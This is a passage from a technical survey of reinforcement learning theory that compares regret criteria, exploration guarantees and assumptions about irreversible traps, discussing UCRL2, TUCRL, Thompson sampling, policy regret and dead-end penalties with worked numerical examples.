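The No Heaven assumption matters most in environments that are almost perfect. If the first action in $A$ always paid 1, the agent could stay there forever, because nothing could be better. If it paid 0.999, the assumption would hold and the agent would eventually have to take the exit, risking everything for a possible gain of 0.001 per step. The definition in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* removes this pressure by tolerating a small permanent gap. With a tolerance of 0.1, an agent that earns 0.9 per step could stay in $A$. Cohen and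 colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

The class of environments matters more. If it contains only the true environment, the optimal policy is asymptotically optimal and never enters $z$. If it also contains an environment where the exit leads to a reward of 1 forever, the agent must take the exit to be asymptotically optimal in both. One attempt is enough to tell the two environments apart, but in the true environment it traps the agent in $z$.

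*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that agents which plan for the best case are asymptotically optimal in any finite class of environments. For deterministic environments, it also bounds the number of steps on which such an agent falls well short of the optimal value. This bound does not protect the agent from traps, because entering a trap once is enough to be stuck in it.

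The earlier two-door problem shows the same thing. If waiting in front of the doors gives a reward of 0.9 per step, an agent that waits forever is not asymptotically optimal, because its gap stays near 0.1, but an agent that picks a door at random is, even when it ends up in Hell.

Asymptotic optimality can make destruction certain even when each attempt carries only a small risk and the class contains only two MDPs. Suppose staying in $A$ gives reward 0.9 and pressing a button gives reward 0. In the true MDP, each press leads to $z$ with probability 0.01 and otherwise changes nothing. In the other MDP, each press leads to Heaven with probability 0.5 and otherwise changes nothing. After $n$ presses without effect, the other MDP looks very unlikely, but $n$ such presses still have probability $0.5^n$ in it. If the agent stopped then, it would have a positive probability of missing Heaven forever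 in that MDP, so it would not be asymptotically optimal with probability 1. An agent that meets this criterion therefore keeps pressing, and in the true MDP it eventually enters $z$.

If the guarantee had to hold only with probability 0.999, the agent could stop after ten presses, which it would survive with probability 0.90. The agent is therefore certain to be destroyed partly because the guarantee must hold with probability 1. The breadth of the class determines how many actions the agent must try. In the class of all computable environments, any action might lead to a reward, so the agent must try them all.

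These examples also qualify Lattimore and Hutter's remark that the problem is unavoidable. The two doors show that no learner can avoid every trap in every environment, but an agent in $A$ can avoid $z$ by never taking the exit. It has to take the exit only because the criterion requires optimal behaviour in every environment of the class, including ones where the exit leads to something better.

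### Why a Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which gives each possible environment a probability, and maximises its expected discounted reward. The best-known example is Hutter's AIXI, whose prior covers all computable environments and favours simple ones. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not. Aslanides states a strong form of the result, in which the agent's gap in some environment is exactly 1/2 at every step after a certain time. The agent has decided that it should expect to lose more reward than it gains by exploring further.

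Cohen and colleagues give an example with $\gamma = 0.9$. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or it pays 0 forever. The prior probability of "forever" is 1/2, and the probability of each $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ is $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$. Trying action 1 at step 0 is worthwhile. With probability 1/4 it pays immediately and continues to pay, so the value of one test is at least

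$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for never testing.

If the agent tests again at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that action 1 will ever pay falls to 1/103. The value of any later test is then at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tests again. By the same calculation, a failed test at step 9 or later is already enough to end exploration. If action 1 starts to pay after the agent's last test, the agent continues to earn 1/2 when it could earn 1. An asymptotically optimal agent would keep testing at longer and longer intervals and would eventually find the better action. Testing is safe here, so the Bayes-optimal agent's decision to stop can be a real and permanent loss.

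When testing is dangerous, the same reasoning can protect the agent. Suppose an agent in $A$ believes that the exit leads to a reward of 1 forever with probability $q$ and to $z$ otherwise. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected value of leaving is $q + 0.01(1-q)$ and the value of staying is 0.9, so the agent leaves only if $q$ is above about 0.90. An asymptotically optimal agent must leave no matter how small $q$ is, as long as its class includes the favourable environment. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

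This caution depends on the accuracy of the prior. An agent that wrongly believes $q = 0.95$ walks into $z$ at once. Aslanides also describes a theorem by Leike and Hutter on "dogmatic" priors. For any computable policy, they construct a prior that gives every computable environment some weight but makes that policy the only optimal one, for as long as its expected value stays above a chosen level. Such a prior can, for example, put most of its weight on environments where any deviation from the policy leads to a reward of 0 forever, so the agent never deviates and never finds out that it was wrong.

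Bayes-optimal agents satisfy the criterion in some classes of environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows this for finite MDPs in which the agent can always return to every state, provided that the agent's effective horizon keeps growing. As the horizon grows, exploring everything from scratch takes a vanishing share of the time the agent cares about, so exploration is always worthwhile eventually. If the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can prevent the agent from exploring enough even in these MDPs.

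## Assumptions under which the two kinds of regret agree

Current-state regret, discounted regret and asymptotic optimality leave out most or all of the reward lost by entering a trap. Many theorists avoid this problem by assuming that the agent cannot enter a trap. Current-state regret then equals start-state regret, so a bound on one is also a bound on the other.

The two kinds of regret differ by the lost gain, which is the sum of $g^*(s_1) - g^*(s_t)$ over the run. If the optimal gain is the same in every state the agent can reach from $s_1$, every term is zero, so the two agree for every agent and in every run.

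The expected lost gain stays at zero under a slightly weaker condition, which is that no action in a reachable state lowers the optimal gain on average. The earlier lottery between two rooms satisfies this condition because the agent's choices do not affect the odds. The result holds for every agent only if the condition is met, since an agent that takes an action that lowers the optimal gain on average has a positive expected lost gain from the next step on.

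Most theorems assume more than this. The table orders the assumptions from strongest to weakest, so each row covers every environment that the rows above it cover.

| Assumption | Requirement | Example that fails the stronger ones |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating | Some policy leads from each state to each other state | The house with the ordinary door |
| Weakly communicating | The same, apart from states that every policy leaves for good | The robot that arrives in a crate |
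| Constant optimal gain | $g^*(s)$ is the same in every state | The three-state loop with an exit to a state that pays 1 forever |
| Gain-preserving actions | No action lowers the optimal gain on average | The lottery between two rooms |

Some older theorems require even more than the top row, namely that every policy sooner or later reaches every state.

### Finite diameter

Jaksch and colleagues measure how well connected an MDP is by its diameter,

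$$D = \max_{s \ne s'} \min_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi[\text{steps needed to get from } s \text{ to } s'].$$

A finite MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter $D$ is finite. A finite diameter seems necessary for any interesting regret bound, because a learner who explores may end up in a bad part of the MDP and need up to $D$ steps to get out.

Their algorithm, UCRL2, works in episodes. At the start of each episode, it considers all the MDPs that are statistically compatible with its data, picks the one with the highest optimal gain, and computes the best policy for that MDP. It follows this policy until it has used some action in some state as often in the current episode as in all earlier ones together. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret is at most

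$$34\,D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}.$$

They also prove that, for large enough $D$ and $T$, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ in some MDP with diameter $D$.

When the diameter is finite, the two kinds of regret are equal, but a mistake can still lose a lot of reward. Suppose the agent in the earlier environment with states $A$ and $z$ returns from $z$ to $A$ with a small probability at each step. The optimal gain is now 0.9 in both states. The next table shows the regret over 10,000 steps of an agent that takes the exit at once and, if it returns to $A$, uses the first action from then on.

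| Chance of return per step | Diameter | Current-state regret | Start-state regret |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 5,689 | 5,689 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 8,954 | 8,954 |
| 0 | infinite | −0.1 | 8,999 |

Start-state regret rises gradually as returning becomes less likely. Current-state regret also rises, reaching 8,954, and then drops to −0.1 when the chance of returning reaches zero. Yet in 10,000 steps, an agent in $z$ could hardly tell a one-in-a-million chance of returning from no chance.

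When the diameter is a million, the UCRL2 bound is far larger than $T$, so it does not help. According to Fruit and colleagues, UCRL2 may need on the order of $D^2 \Gamma S A$ steps before its regret becomes sublinear, where $\Gamma$ is again the largest number of states that can follow any one choice. For this diameter, that is trillions of steps. The communicating assumption is therefore useful only if the agent can undo its mistakes in much less time than the run lasts.

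### Weakly communicating MDPs and constant gain

The robot cannot return to its crate, so its MDP has an infinite diameter, although leaving does not reduce its long-run reward. Bartlett and Tewari (2012) cover such cases in *REGAL*. They point out that no regret guarantee is possible for general MDPs without changing the criterion, because the agent might start where it cannot reach the best states. They therefore take weakly communicating MDPs as the most general class.

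Their bound is of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is an upper limit on the span of the optimal bias. The span is the difference between the bias's largest and smallest values, and it measures how much total reward an agent loses by starting in the worst state instead of the best one. It is never larger than the diameter and can be far smaller.

Bartlett and Tewari illustrate the difference with two states. State 1 pays $1-\alpha$. One action there keeps the agent in state 1, and the other leads to state 2 with probability $\varepsilon$. State 2 pays 1, and the agent cannot leave it. The diameter is infinite, but the span is only $\alpha/\varepsilon$, which is 10 when $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. This MDP is not weakly communicating, because the agent can stay in state 1 forever. But its optimal gain is 1 in both states, and the calculation uses nothing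 else about how the states connect.

Dai calls the condition of constant optimal gain "recoverability". By Blackwell's expansion, this condition also keeps the range of discounted values bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The earlier conversion of discounted regret into average-reward regret depended on that range.

With the weaker assumption, however, the learner must know $H$. Bartlett and Tewari also proposed a version, REGAL.D, that replaces this knowledge with repeated guesses about how long an episode will last, but Fruit and colleagues found an error in its proof. The proof substitutes the guess, which is an upper limit on the episode's true length, into a term with a minus sign, where it needs a lower limit. Fruit and colleagues could not repair the proof.

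They also question some bounds for posterior sampling (Thompson sampling) that are proportional to the largest span of any MDP the method might draw. For example, an MDP might have two states that pay 0 and 1, with a single action that switches between them with probability $\theta$. For every positive $\theta$, the optimal gain is 1/2 in both states and the span is $1/(2\theta)$. At $\theta = 0$, the gains are 0 and 1. A prior spread over all positive values of $\theta$ excludes the one MDP whose gain differs between states, but the span still has no upper limit, so the bound is infinite.

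### Resets

A reset gives the agent a way back that the environment does not otherwise provide. Fruit and colleagues mention that standard test problems with a reset, such as Mountain Car and Atari games, automatically satisfy the assumption their theorem requires.

Suppose something returns the agent to $A$ after every 100 steps. The best plan is to use the first action 99 times and take the exit on the last step, which earns 90.1 per round on average. An agent that takes the exit at the start of a round earns 1 and loses 89.1. It loses that amount only once if it learns from the mistake, but 8,910 if it repeats the mistake in all 100 rounds of a 10,000-step run. Both kinds of regret include these losses, because the optimal gain is now 0.901 per step at every point in the cycle.

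Dai instead makes the reset an action that the agent can choose at any time. The reset gives no reward and leads to the initial state with certainty. If the agent can reach every state from the initial one, the MDP becomes communicating. An agent that enters $z$ and resets at once receives rewards of 1 and 0 instead of an expected 0.9 at each step, so it loses 0.8 in total.

Adding this action can also change which policy is optimal. If the best action in $A$ gave a reward of only 0.4, the agent could average a reward of 0.5 per step by repeatedly taking the exit and resetting. Dai is considering robots whose developers replace worn parts or clear the workspace during training but will not be there after deployment. Dai therefore assumes that resets do not raise the optimal gain of the initial state, so the benchmark policy never needs to reset.

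Dai's algorithm, Reset-UCRL, is a version of UCRL2 that is given the exact effect of a reset. In a small simulation, it earned more reward and used fewer resets than UCRL2 and a refined variant of UCRL2. It never reset in the best region.

When the agent can be reset, the question is how often someone has to rescue it, rather than whether it can recover. Dai suggests measuring regret over repeated starts as well as over steps, and conjectures that the expected regret must grow at least in proportion to the number of separate regions. Dai reasons by analogy with bandits, since each region resembles an option that the learner has to try.

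### States the agent can never reach

Fruit and colleagues present TUCRL as the first algorithm that learns efficiently in any finite MDP without prior knowledge. It deals with unreachable states, such as impossible brick walls in Breakout. It does not deal with traps, although the title mentions non-communicating MDPs, which might suggest that it does.

UCRL2 keeps trying to reach such states because it assumes that they give the highest possible reward and that every action has the highest probability of leading there that the data allow. This probability shrinks as the agent tries the action without success, but it never reaches zero. The algorithm then compares policies by their gain, which ignores travel time. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance per step of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 forever has a gain of 1, at least as high as the gain of any plan based on real experience.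 UCRL2 therefore never stops trying, and its regret grows linearly.

Ignoring every unseen state would not work either, because the agent might then never discover a good region. TUCRL instead allows for the possibility that an action leads to an unseen state only until the agent has tried that action in the given state about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times. After that, it sets the probability to zero.

With $SA = 100$, the limit is 100 tries at step 1,000,000 and 200 tries at step 4,000,000. Because the limit rises, the algorithm periodically reconsiders actions it had ruled out. It uses at most about $2\sqrt{S_C A T}$ steps, plus a constant, on actions below the limit, where $S_C$ is the number of states the agent can reach.

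Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of TUCRL is with high probability at most of order

$$D_C\sqrt{\Gamma_C S_C A T} + D_C^2 S^3 A.$$

$D_C$ and $\Gamma_C$ are the values of $D$ and $\Gamma$ for the reachable states alone. The unreachable states affect only the part of the regret bound that does not grow with $\sqrt{T}$. That part covers an early period in which regret may be linear.

Fruit and colleagues tested TUCRL on a simulated taxi that has to pick up and deliver a passenger. The usual description has 500 states, of which 100 are unreachable. In runs of up to about 300 million steps, UCRL2's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned. After they removed the 100 states, the two performed similarly, with UCRL2 slightly ahead. SCAL, an algorithm that must be given a limit on the bias span in advance, did better than TUCRL there.

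In a second test with three states, one of them unreachable, TUCRL's regret grew roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ over about 14 million steps. It jumped each time the algorithm searched again for the unreachable state. SCAL's regret appeared to grow only logarithmically.

The averages come from 20 runs. The experimenters shrank the confidence intervals to 1 per cent of their theoretical width for the taxi problem and 5 per cent for the three-state problem, so the tests support the idea behind TUCRL more than the exact algorithm in the theorem.

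### Why logarithmic regret takes so long

The jumps in TUCRL's regret reflect a general limit, which Fruit and colleagues prove with a family of two-state MDPs. The agent starts in a state $x$, where action $d$ gives reward 1/2 and stays in $x$. Action $b$ gives reward 0 and leads with probability $\varepsilon$ to a state $y$, where the agent can get a reward of 1 per step. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the optimal gain is 1 and the diameter is $1/\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0$, the agent can never reach $y$, so the optimal gain from $x$ is 1/2.

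An algorithm that does not know $\varepsilon$ has to decide how often to try $b$. If its regret at $\varepsilon = 0$ is only $\ln T$, it can try $b$ about $2\ln T$ times, because each try adds 1/2 to the regret there. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the algorithm needs 100 tries on average to reach $y$. It makes that many only when $\ln T$ reaches about 50, in a run of about $5 \times 10^{21}$ steps. In much shorter runs, it usually never reaches $y$ and loses about half the available reward. An algorithm with a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ can make 100 tries in a run of 2,500 steps.

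More generally, if the regret at $\varepsilon = 0$ is of order $(\ln T)^\beta$, the period of linear regret lasts for about $e^{D^{1/\beta}}$ steps when $\varepsilon$ is small but positive. The logarithmic regret and the long linear period occur in different MDPs of the family, and the learner cannot know in advance which one it is in. Fruit and colleagues conclude that an algorithm should give up logarithmic regret to learn in a reasonable time. Their result concerns what an agent loses by looking for better states. An agent that starts in $x$ cannot enter a trap in any of these MDPs.

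The long-run theory is now nearly complete for communicating MDPs. Boone gives an algorithm whose expected regret in every communicating MDP $M$ is $K(M)\log T$ plus terms that grow more slowly. An earlier lower bound by Boone and Odalric-Ambrym Maillard shows that no algorithm with consistently low regret can have a smaller constant than $K(M)$. This constant measures the least regret an algorithm can incur while collecting enough evidence to rule out every alternative MDP that matches $M$ along the optimal routes but has different optimal policies.

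To collect that evidence, the agent has to repeat suboptimal actions more and more often as $T$ grows. It can do this only if it can return to the states where those actions are available.

### What TUCRL assumes about the starting state

For multichain MDPs, Fruit and colleagues make the assumption described earlier, that the agent can return to $s_1$ from every state it can reach. The lost gain is therefore zero, and $g^*(s_1)$ is a sound benchmark. The other states may include traps, but these don't affect the agent's regret because it never visits them.

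The assumption also excludes some harmless environments, such as the one with the robot in the crate, because the robot cannot return to where it started. The analysis of TUCRL assumes that the agent can return to every state it has visited. This is false for the crate, and Fruit and colleagues leave this case as an open question.

An agent in $A$ with an exit to $z$ violates the assumption for a more serious reason, which is that it can make an irreversible mistake. The theorem does not bound how often TUCRL would do so.

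### Recoverable environments

Leike and colleagues state a similar assumption for environments that need not be MDPs. They compare two agents at step $t$. One has followed the optimal policy $\pi^*$ from the beginning. The other has followed some policy $\pi$, possibly the worst one, and switches to the optimal policy now. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected optimal values vanishes even for the worst $\pi$:

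$$\sup_\pi \Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\big[V^*(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[V^*(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

In the environment with $A$ and $z$, the difference stays at about 0.9, because one agent is still in $A$ and the other may be in $z$.

Under a fixed discount factor, even the house with the ordinary door fails the test. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the normalised optimal value is 0.8 in room B and 0.792 in room A, because the robot in room A spends one step without reward at the door. The gap of 0.008 never shrinks, because the robot always looks equally far ahead.

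The remedy is an effective horizon that grows with time. Leike and colleagues suggest the weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$. At step 10,000, 99 per cent of the weight falls on about the next 940 steps, and at step 1,000,000 on about the next 9,200. The loss from walking through the door then tends to zero. They note that every weakly communicating finite MDP is recoverable if the horizon grows in this way, even if the agent observes the state only partially.

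In a finite MDP with such a horizon, $V^*$ approaches the optimal gain of the current state. The definition then amounts to the weakest condition in the table at the start of this section, which is that no action the agent can ever take lowers the optimal gain on average.

Leike and colleagues prove that in a recoverable environment, the regret of any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean grows more slowly than the number of steps $m$. They measure regret from the start, against the policy that would have earned the most in the first $m$ steps. Their proof compares the agent's policy with this best policy late in the run, each with its own history.

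1. The best policy's value is at most the optimal value after its own history.
2. By recoverability, that optimal value is on average almost the same as the optimal value after the agent's history, whatever mistakes the agent has made.
3. By asymptotic optimality, the agent's own value is on average close to the optimal value after its history.
4. So from some step on, the agent's expected discounted future reward is almost as high as that of the best policy. If the effective horizon grows more slowly than $t$, the same holds for the undiscounted average reward.

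Asymptotic optimality alone gives only step 3. Step 2 rules out the agent that walks into a trap and then counts as optimal there.

Step 4 requires the horizon to grow slowly. If it grew in proportion to $t$, the agent could repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its time exploring. The theorem applies to Thompson sampling, which therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class, although the proof gives no rate. Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment and maximises discounted reward can have linear regret, as with the risky shortcut in the three-state loop.

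### When the assumption is false

As with the two doors, an agent in $A$ can find out whether the exit leads to a trap only by taking it, so the assumption has to come from someone who knows the environment. If that person is wrong, the algorithm still explores as though it could undo every action.

UCRL2 would take the exit from $A$. As it gathers data, its highest plausible estimates for the first two actions fall towards 0.9 and 0.8. It has never tried the exit, so the highest plausible reward is still 1 both for the exit and in $z$. It would enter $z$ within tens of thousands of steps at most, and stay there.

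Suppose the designer believed that the diameter was 10. For $T = 10^{10}$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the UCRL2 bound on regret would then be about $6 \times 10^8$. The start-state regret would be about $9 \times 10^9$, fifteen times the bound. Current-state regret would be at most a few thousand, because it stops changing once the agent is in $z$. A designer who checked the bound by adding up $g^*(s_t) - r_t$ would find a total far below it.

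## Criteria that charge separately for reaching worse states

A designer who is unsure whether an environment has traps can keep a forward-looking measure and add a separate charge for reaching a worse state. For average reward, the lost gain is such a charge. Researchers have defined similar charges for discounted reward, for games against an opponent who reacts to the learner, and for planning towards a goal.

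### State regret and residual regret

Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, divide discounted regret into three parts. They run the agent's policy $\pi$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ separately from $s_1$ and split the comparison after $n$ steps. In the notation used here, the parts are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{F}(n) &= \gamma^{-n}\Big(\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\Big]\Big),\\
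\mathcal{S}(n) &= \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\big[V^*(s_{n+1})\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[V^*(s_{n+1})\big],\\
\mathcal{R}(n) &= \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[V^*(s_{n+1})\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=n+1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-n-1}r_t\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The expected finite-time regret, $\mathcal{F}(n)$, is the reward the agent has already lost. The expected state regret, $\mathcal{S}(n)$, compares the states the two policies have reached, assuming optimal behaviour from then on. The expected residual regret, $\mathcal{R}(n)$, is what the agent will lose from its own state by continuing with $\pi$ instead of switching to the optimal policy. $\mathcal{R}(n)$ is the average of the gap that the changing-policy version of discounted regret sums.

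The three parts add up to $\gamma^{-n}\big(V^*(s_1)-V^\pi(s_1)\big)$. The difference in parentheses is the agent's total shortfall from the start, and the factor $\gamma^{-n}$ converts it to its value after $n$ steps by undoing $n$ steps of discounting. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{S}(n)$ approaches the expected lost gain at step $n+1$.

The table shows the split after 100 steps in the environment with $A$ and $z$, at $\gamma = 0.99$.

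| Behaviour | Finite-time | State | Residual | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always take the first action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always take the second action | 17.3 | 0 | 10 | 27.3 |
| Take the exit at once | 153.1 | 90 | 0 | 243.1 |
| Take the first action 100 times, then the exit | 0 | 0 | 89 | 89 |

The agent in the last row is about to enter the trap, so its residual regret is 89. One step later, its residual regret is 0 and its state regret is 90. If someone tracked only residual regret, the agent would seem to have improved by entering $z$.

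Adelman and colleagues nevertheless focus on the residual part. They argue that ordinary regret can grow linearly even when an agent has learned everything there is to learn. In one of their examples, an agent makes the wrong first choice and enters a state where its two actions give rewards of 0 and 0.5 forever. The other choice would have led to a reward of 1 forever. The agent discovers its error after one reward and takes the better action from then on. Its residual regret is then 0, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ its state regret stays at 50.

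Adelman and colleagues' main theorem is that, with finitely many candidate environments, Thompson sampling's expected residual regret falls to zero exponentially fast if every action in every state gives some evidence about which candidate is true. They illustrate this with a simulated problem that has two actions and only one state, so state regret is always zero. Over 100 runs, the algorithm took about 40 steps on average to settle on the better action.

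The theorem also requires every transition density to be strictly positive, which the paper acknowledges rules out absorbing states. In a finite MDP, this means that any action can lead to any state in a single step, so there are no traps. State regret then also tends to zero, because Thompson sampling acts optimally with a probability that tends to 1 and the agent's distribution over states approaches that of the optimal policy. The theorem does not cover environments with traps, where the separate charge matters most. In those environments, even an algorithm that drove residual regret to zero could still incur finite-time and state regret.

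Adelman and colleagues call those two parts "sunk" because the agent can no longer change them after $n$ steps. Neither this reasoning nor the earlier argument that past losses cannot be undone applies to someone choosing an algorithm before the run.

### Policy regret

The same problem arises in online learning, where a player repeatedly chooses an action and an adversary sets the losses. The adversary may be a person, a market or any process that reacts to the player. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let the loss $f_t$ in each round, between 0 and 1, depend on every action so far. If the player's actions are $X_1, X_2, \dots$, the standard regret against the best single action is

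$$\max_{y}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t) - f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\Big].$$

The comparator takes action $y$ in round $t$, but the adversary reacts as if it had taken the player's actions in all earlier rounds. Policy regret instead charges the comparator the losses that its own actions would have produced:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big] - \min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

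In the environment with $A$ and $z$, let the loss be 1 minus the expected reward. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that exits immediately has a total loss of 9,999, and one that always takes the first action has a total loss of 1,000. The exiting agent's policy regret is therefore 8,999, the same as its start-state regret. Its standard regret is 0 because no action has a lower loss than exiting in the first round, and from the second round on the comparator is also in $z$, where every action has a loss of 1.

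Arora and colleagues point out that a player can have low standard regret by choosing well or by making its competitors look bad. For example, it can find an action that always leads the adversary to assign a loss of 1 to every choice in the next round. If the player keeps repeating that action, its standard regret stops growing.

They prove that no player can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. Let $y$ be an action that the player takes in the first round with probability $p > 0$. The adversary sets the first loss to 0. Every later loss is 1 if the player began with $y$, and 0 otherwise. The player's expected loss is $p(T-1)$, while repeating any other action gives a total loss of 0. With two actions, the adversary can choose $y$ so that $p$ is at least 1/2, which gives a policy regret of at least $(T-1)/2$, although the standard regret is zero.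 This is the two-door problem again, with Hell behind the door the player is more likely to choose.

A guarantee becomes possible if the adversary's memory is limited, meaning that each loss depends only on the current action and the $m$ actions before it. The method is to repeat each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau > m$, and to give an ordinary learning algorithm only the average loss of each batch. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the adversary no longer remembers any other action, so the losses are exactly those of a player who had always taken this one. If the ordinary algorithm has a standard regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

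$$\tau\,R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The middle term covers the $m$ rounds at the start of each batch in which earlier actions still affect the loss. With EXP3, a standard randomised algorithm for choosing among $k$ actions, and the best batch size, the bound is

$$(m+1)\,(7k\ln k)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

plus smaller terms. For two actions, $m = 1$ and a million rounds, the batches last 47 rounds and the bound is about 43,000, or 0.043 per round. For $m = 10$ it rises to about 235,000.

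Limited memory rules out traps because no action can affect the losses more than $m$ rounds later. Taking the exit from $A$ raises every later loss, so no finite $m$ describes that environment. Arora and colleagues compare their assumption to Ryabko and Hutter's work on environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes. The assumption also resembles a finite diameter, since the bound weakens as the effects of mistakes last longer.

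The two kinds of regret can differ even when there are no traps. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an adversary that remembers only the player's last two actions. If those two actions are the same, the player earns 1/2 for repeating the action and 1 for switching. If they differ, the player earns 0 whatever it does. A player that always repeats one action earns about 5,000 in 10,000 rounds, the most possible, but its standard regret is also about 5,000 because switching in any single round would have earned 1 instead of 1/2. A player that always alternates has almost no standard regret but earns almost nothing.

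This result also separates standard regret from current-state regret. The alternating player could start repeating an action at any time and earn 1/2 per round, so the optimal gain is always 1/2 and current-state regret would count the player's loss. Standard regret does not, because its comparator deviates for only one round at a time, which is not enough to escape even a temporary setback.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to games with states, played in episodes that all begin in the same state. A trap in the state therefore lasts only until the end of an episode, but an opponent with unlimited memory can still punish an early policy forever, so regret is again linear. Even if the opponent has limited memory and always follows the same rule, the lower bound is of order $\min\{T, A^{HS}\}$, where $H$ is the number of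 steps per episode. With two actions, four states and five steps, regret can grow linearly for about a million episodes. The paper's algorithms achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ if the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies.

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains the same rate when the learner sees only part of the state, under further assumptions about what its observations reveal. An extension allows the opponent to remember everything, as long as the influence of old policies fades geometrically. Unlimited memory then doesn't create a trap, because the effect of each mistake shrinks quickly enough.

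### Penalties for dead ends

Planning research offers a way to assign an explicit cost to a trap. In a goal problem, each action has a cost and the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. If every policy risks a dead end, where costs continue forever, then every policy has infinite expected cost and the usual criterion cannot rank them. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two alternatives.

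The simpler one sets a finite penalty $D$. Charging it only on entry to a dead end would lead to odd results. Suppose a state has one action, which costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$ and reaches the goal with probability $\varepsilon$ and a dead end otherwise. Its expected cost would be $D+\varepsilon$, more than that of a dead end, although the agent still has a chance of success. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent pay $D$ and give up in any state:

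$$J(s) = \min\Big\{D,\ \min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,J(s')\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $J(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from $s$, and $c(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in $s$. Giving up works like an extra action that costs $D$ and leads straight to the goal, so ordinary planning algorithms can solve the problem.

In one example, a risky route costs 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability, while a safe route costs 3 and always reaches the goal. If reaching the dead end adds a cost of $D$, the expected cost of the risky route is $1 + D/2$.

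| Penalty $D$ | Give up at once | Risky route | Safe route | Cheapest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | Give up |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | Risky route |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Either route |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | Safe route |

The preferred route changes at $D = 4$. If the risky route failed only once in a thousand attempts, the change would come at $D = 2{,}000$. A discount factor implicitly imposes a similar penalty. In the environment with $A$ and $z$, being in the trap instead of in $A$ lowers the discounted return by 90 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and by 900 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

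The other criterion treats the penalty as infinite. It chooses the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to break ties. Of the two routes, it always selects the safe one. This ordering has the same structure as the two equations for the optimal gain. If the goal gave a reward of 1 per step forever and everything else gave 0, the highest probability of reaching the goal would be the optimal gain, and cost would play the role of the bias.

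Kolobov and colleagues prove that the two criteria select the same policies once $D$ is above some finite threshold, which is 4 in the example. They know of no principled way to choose $D$ but consider a suitable value easy to guess. In their tests on 21 planning problems, $D = 500$ always gave a policy optimal under both criteria, and the finite-penalty method was at least ten times faster.

Putting probability first can lead to extreme choices. An agent would take a route with a cost of a million to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, however low the cost of the risky route. Kolobov and colleagues motivate the criterion with climbers on Mount Everest, whose lives cannot be given a finite value. But the criterion maximises the chance of reaching the summit, which is zero for a climber who turns back, so it favours going on even at a 99 per cent risk of death unless the model also counts a safe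 return as a goal. The finite penalty has a related problem, because it is the same for giving up safely as for reaching a dead end.

### Unknown traps

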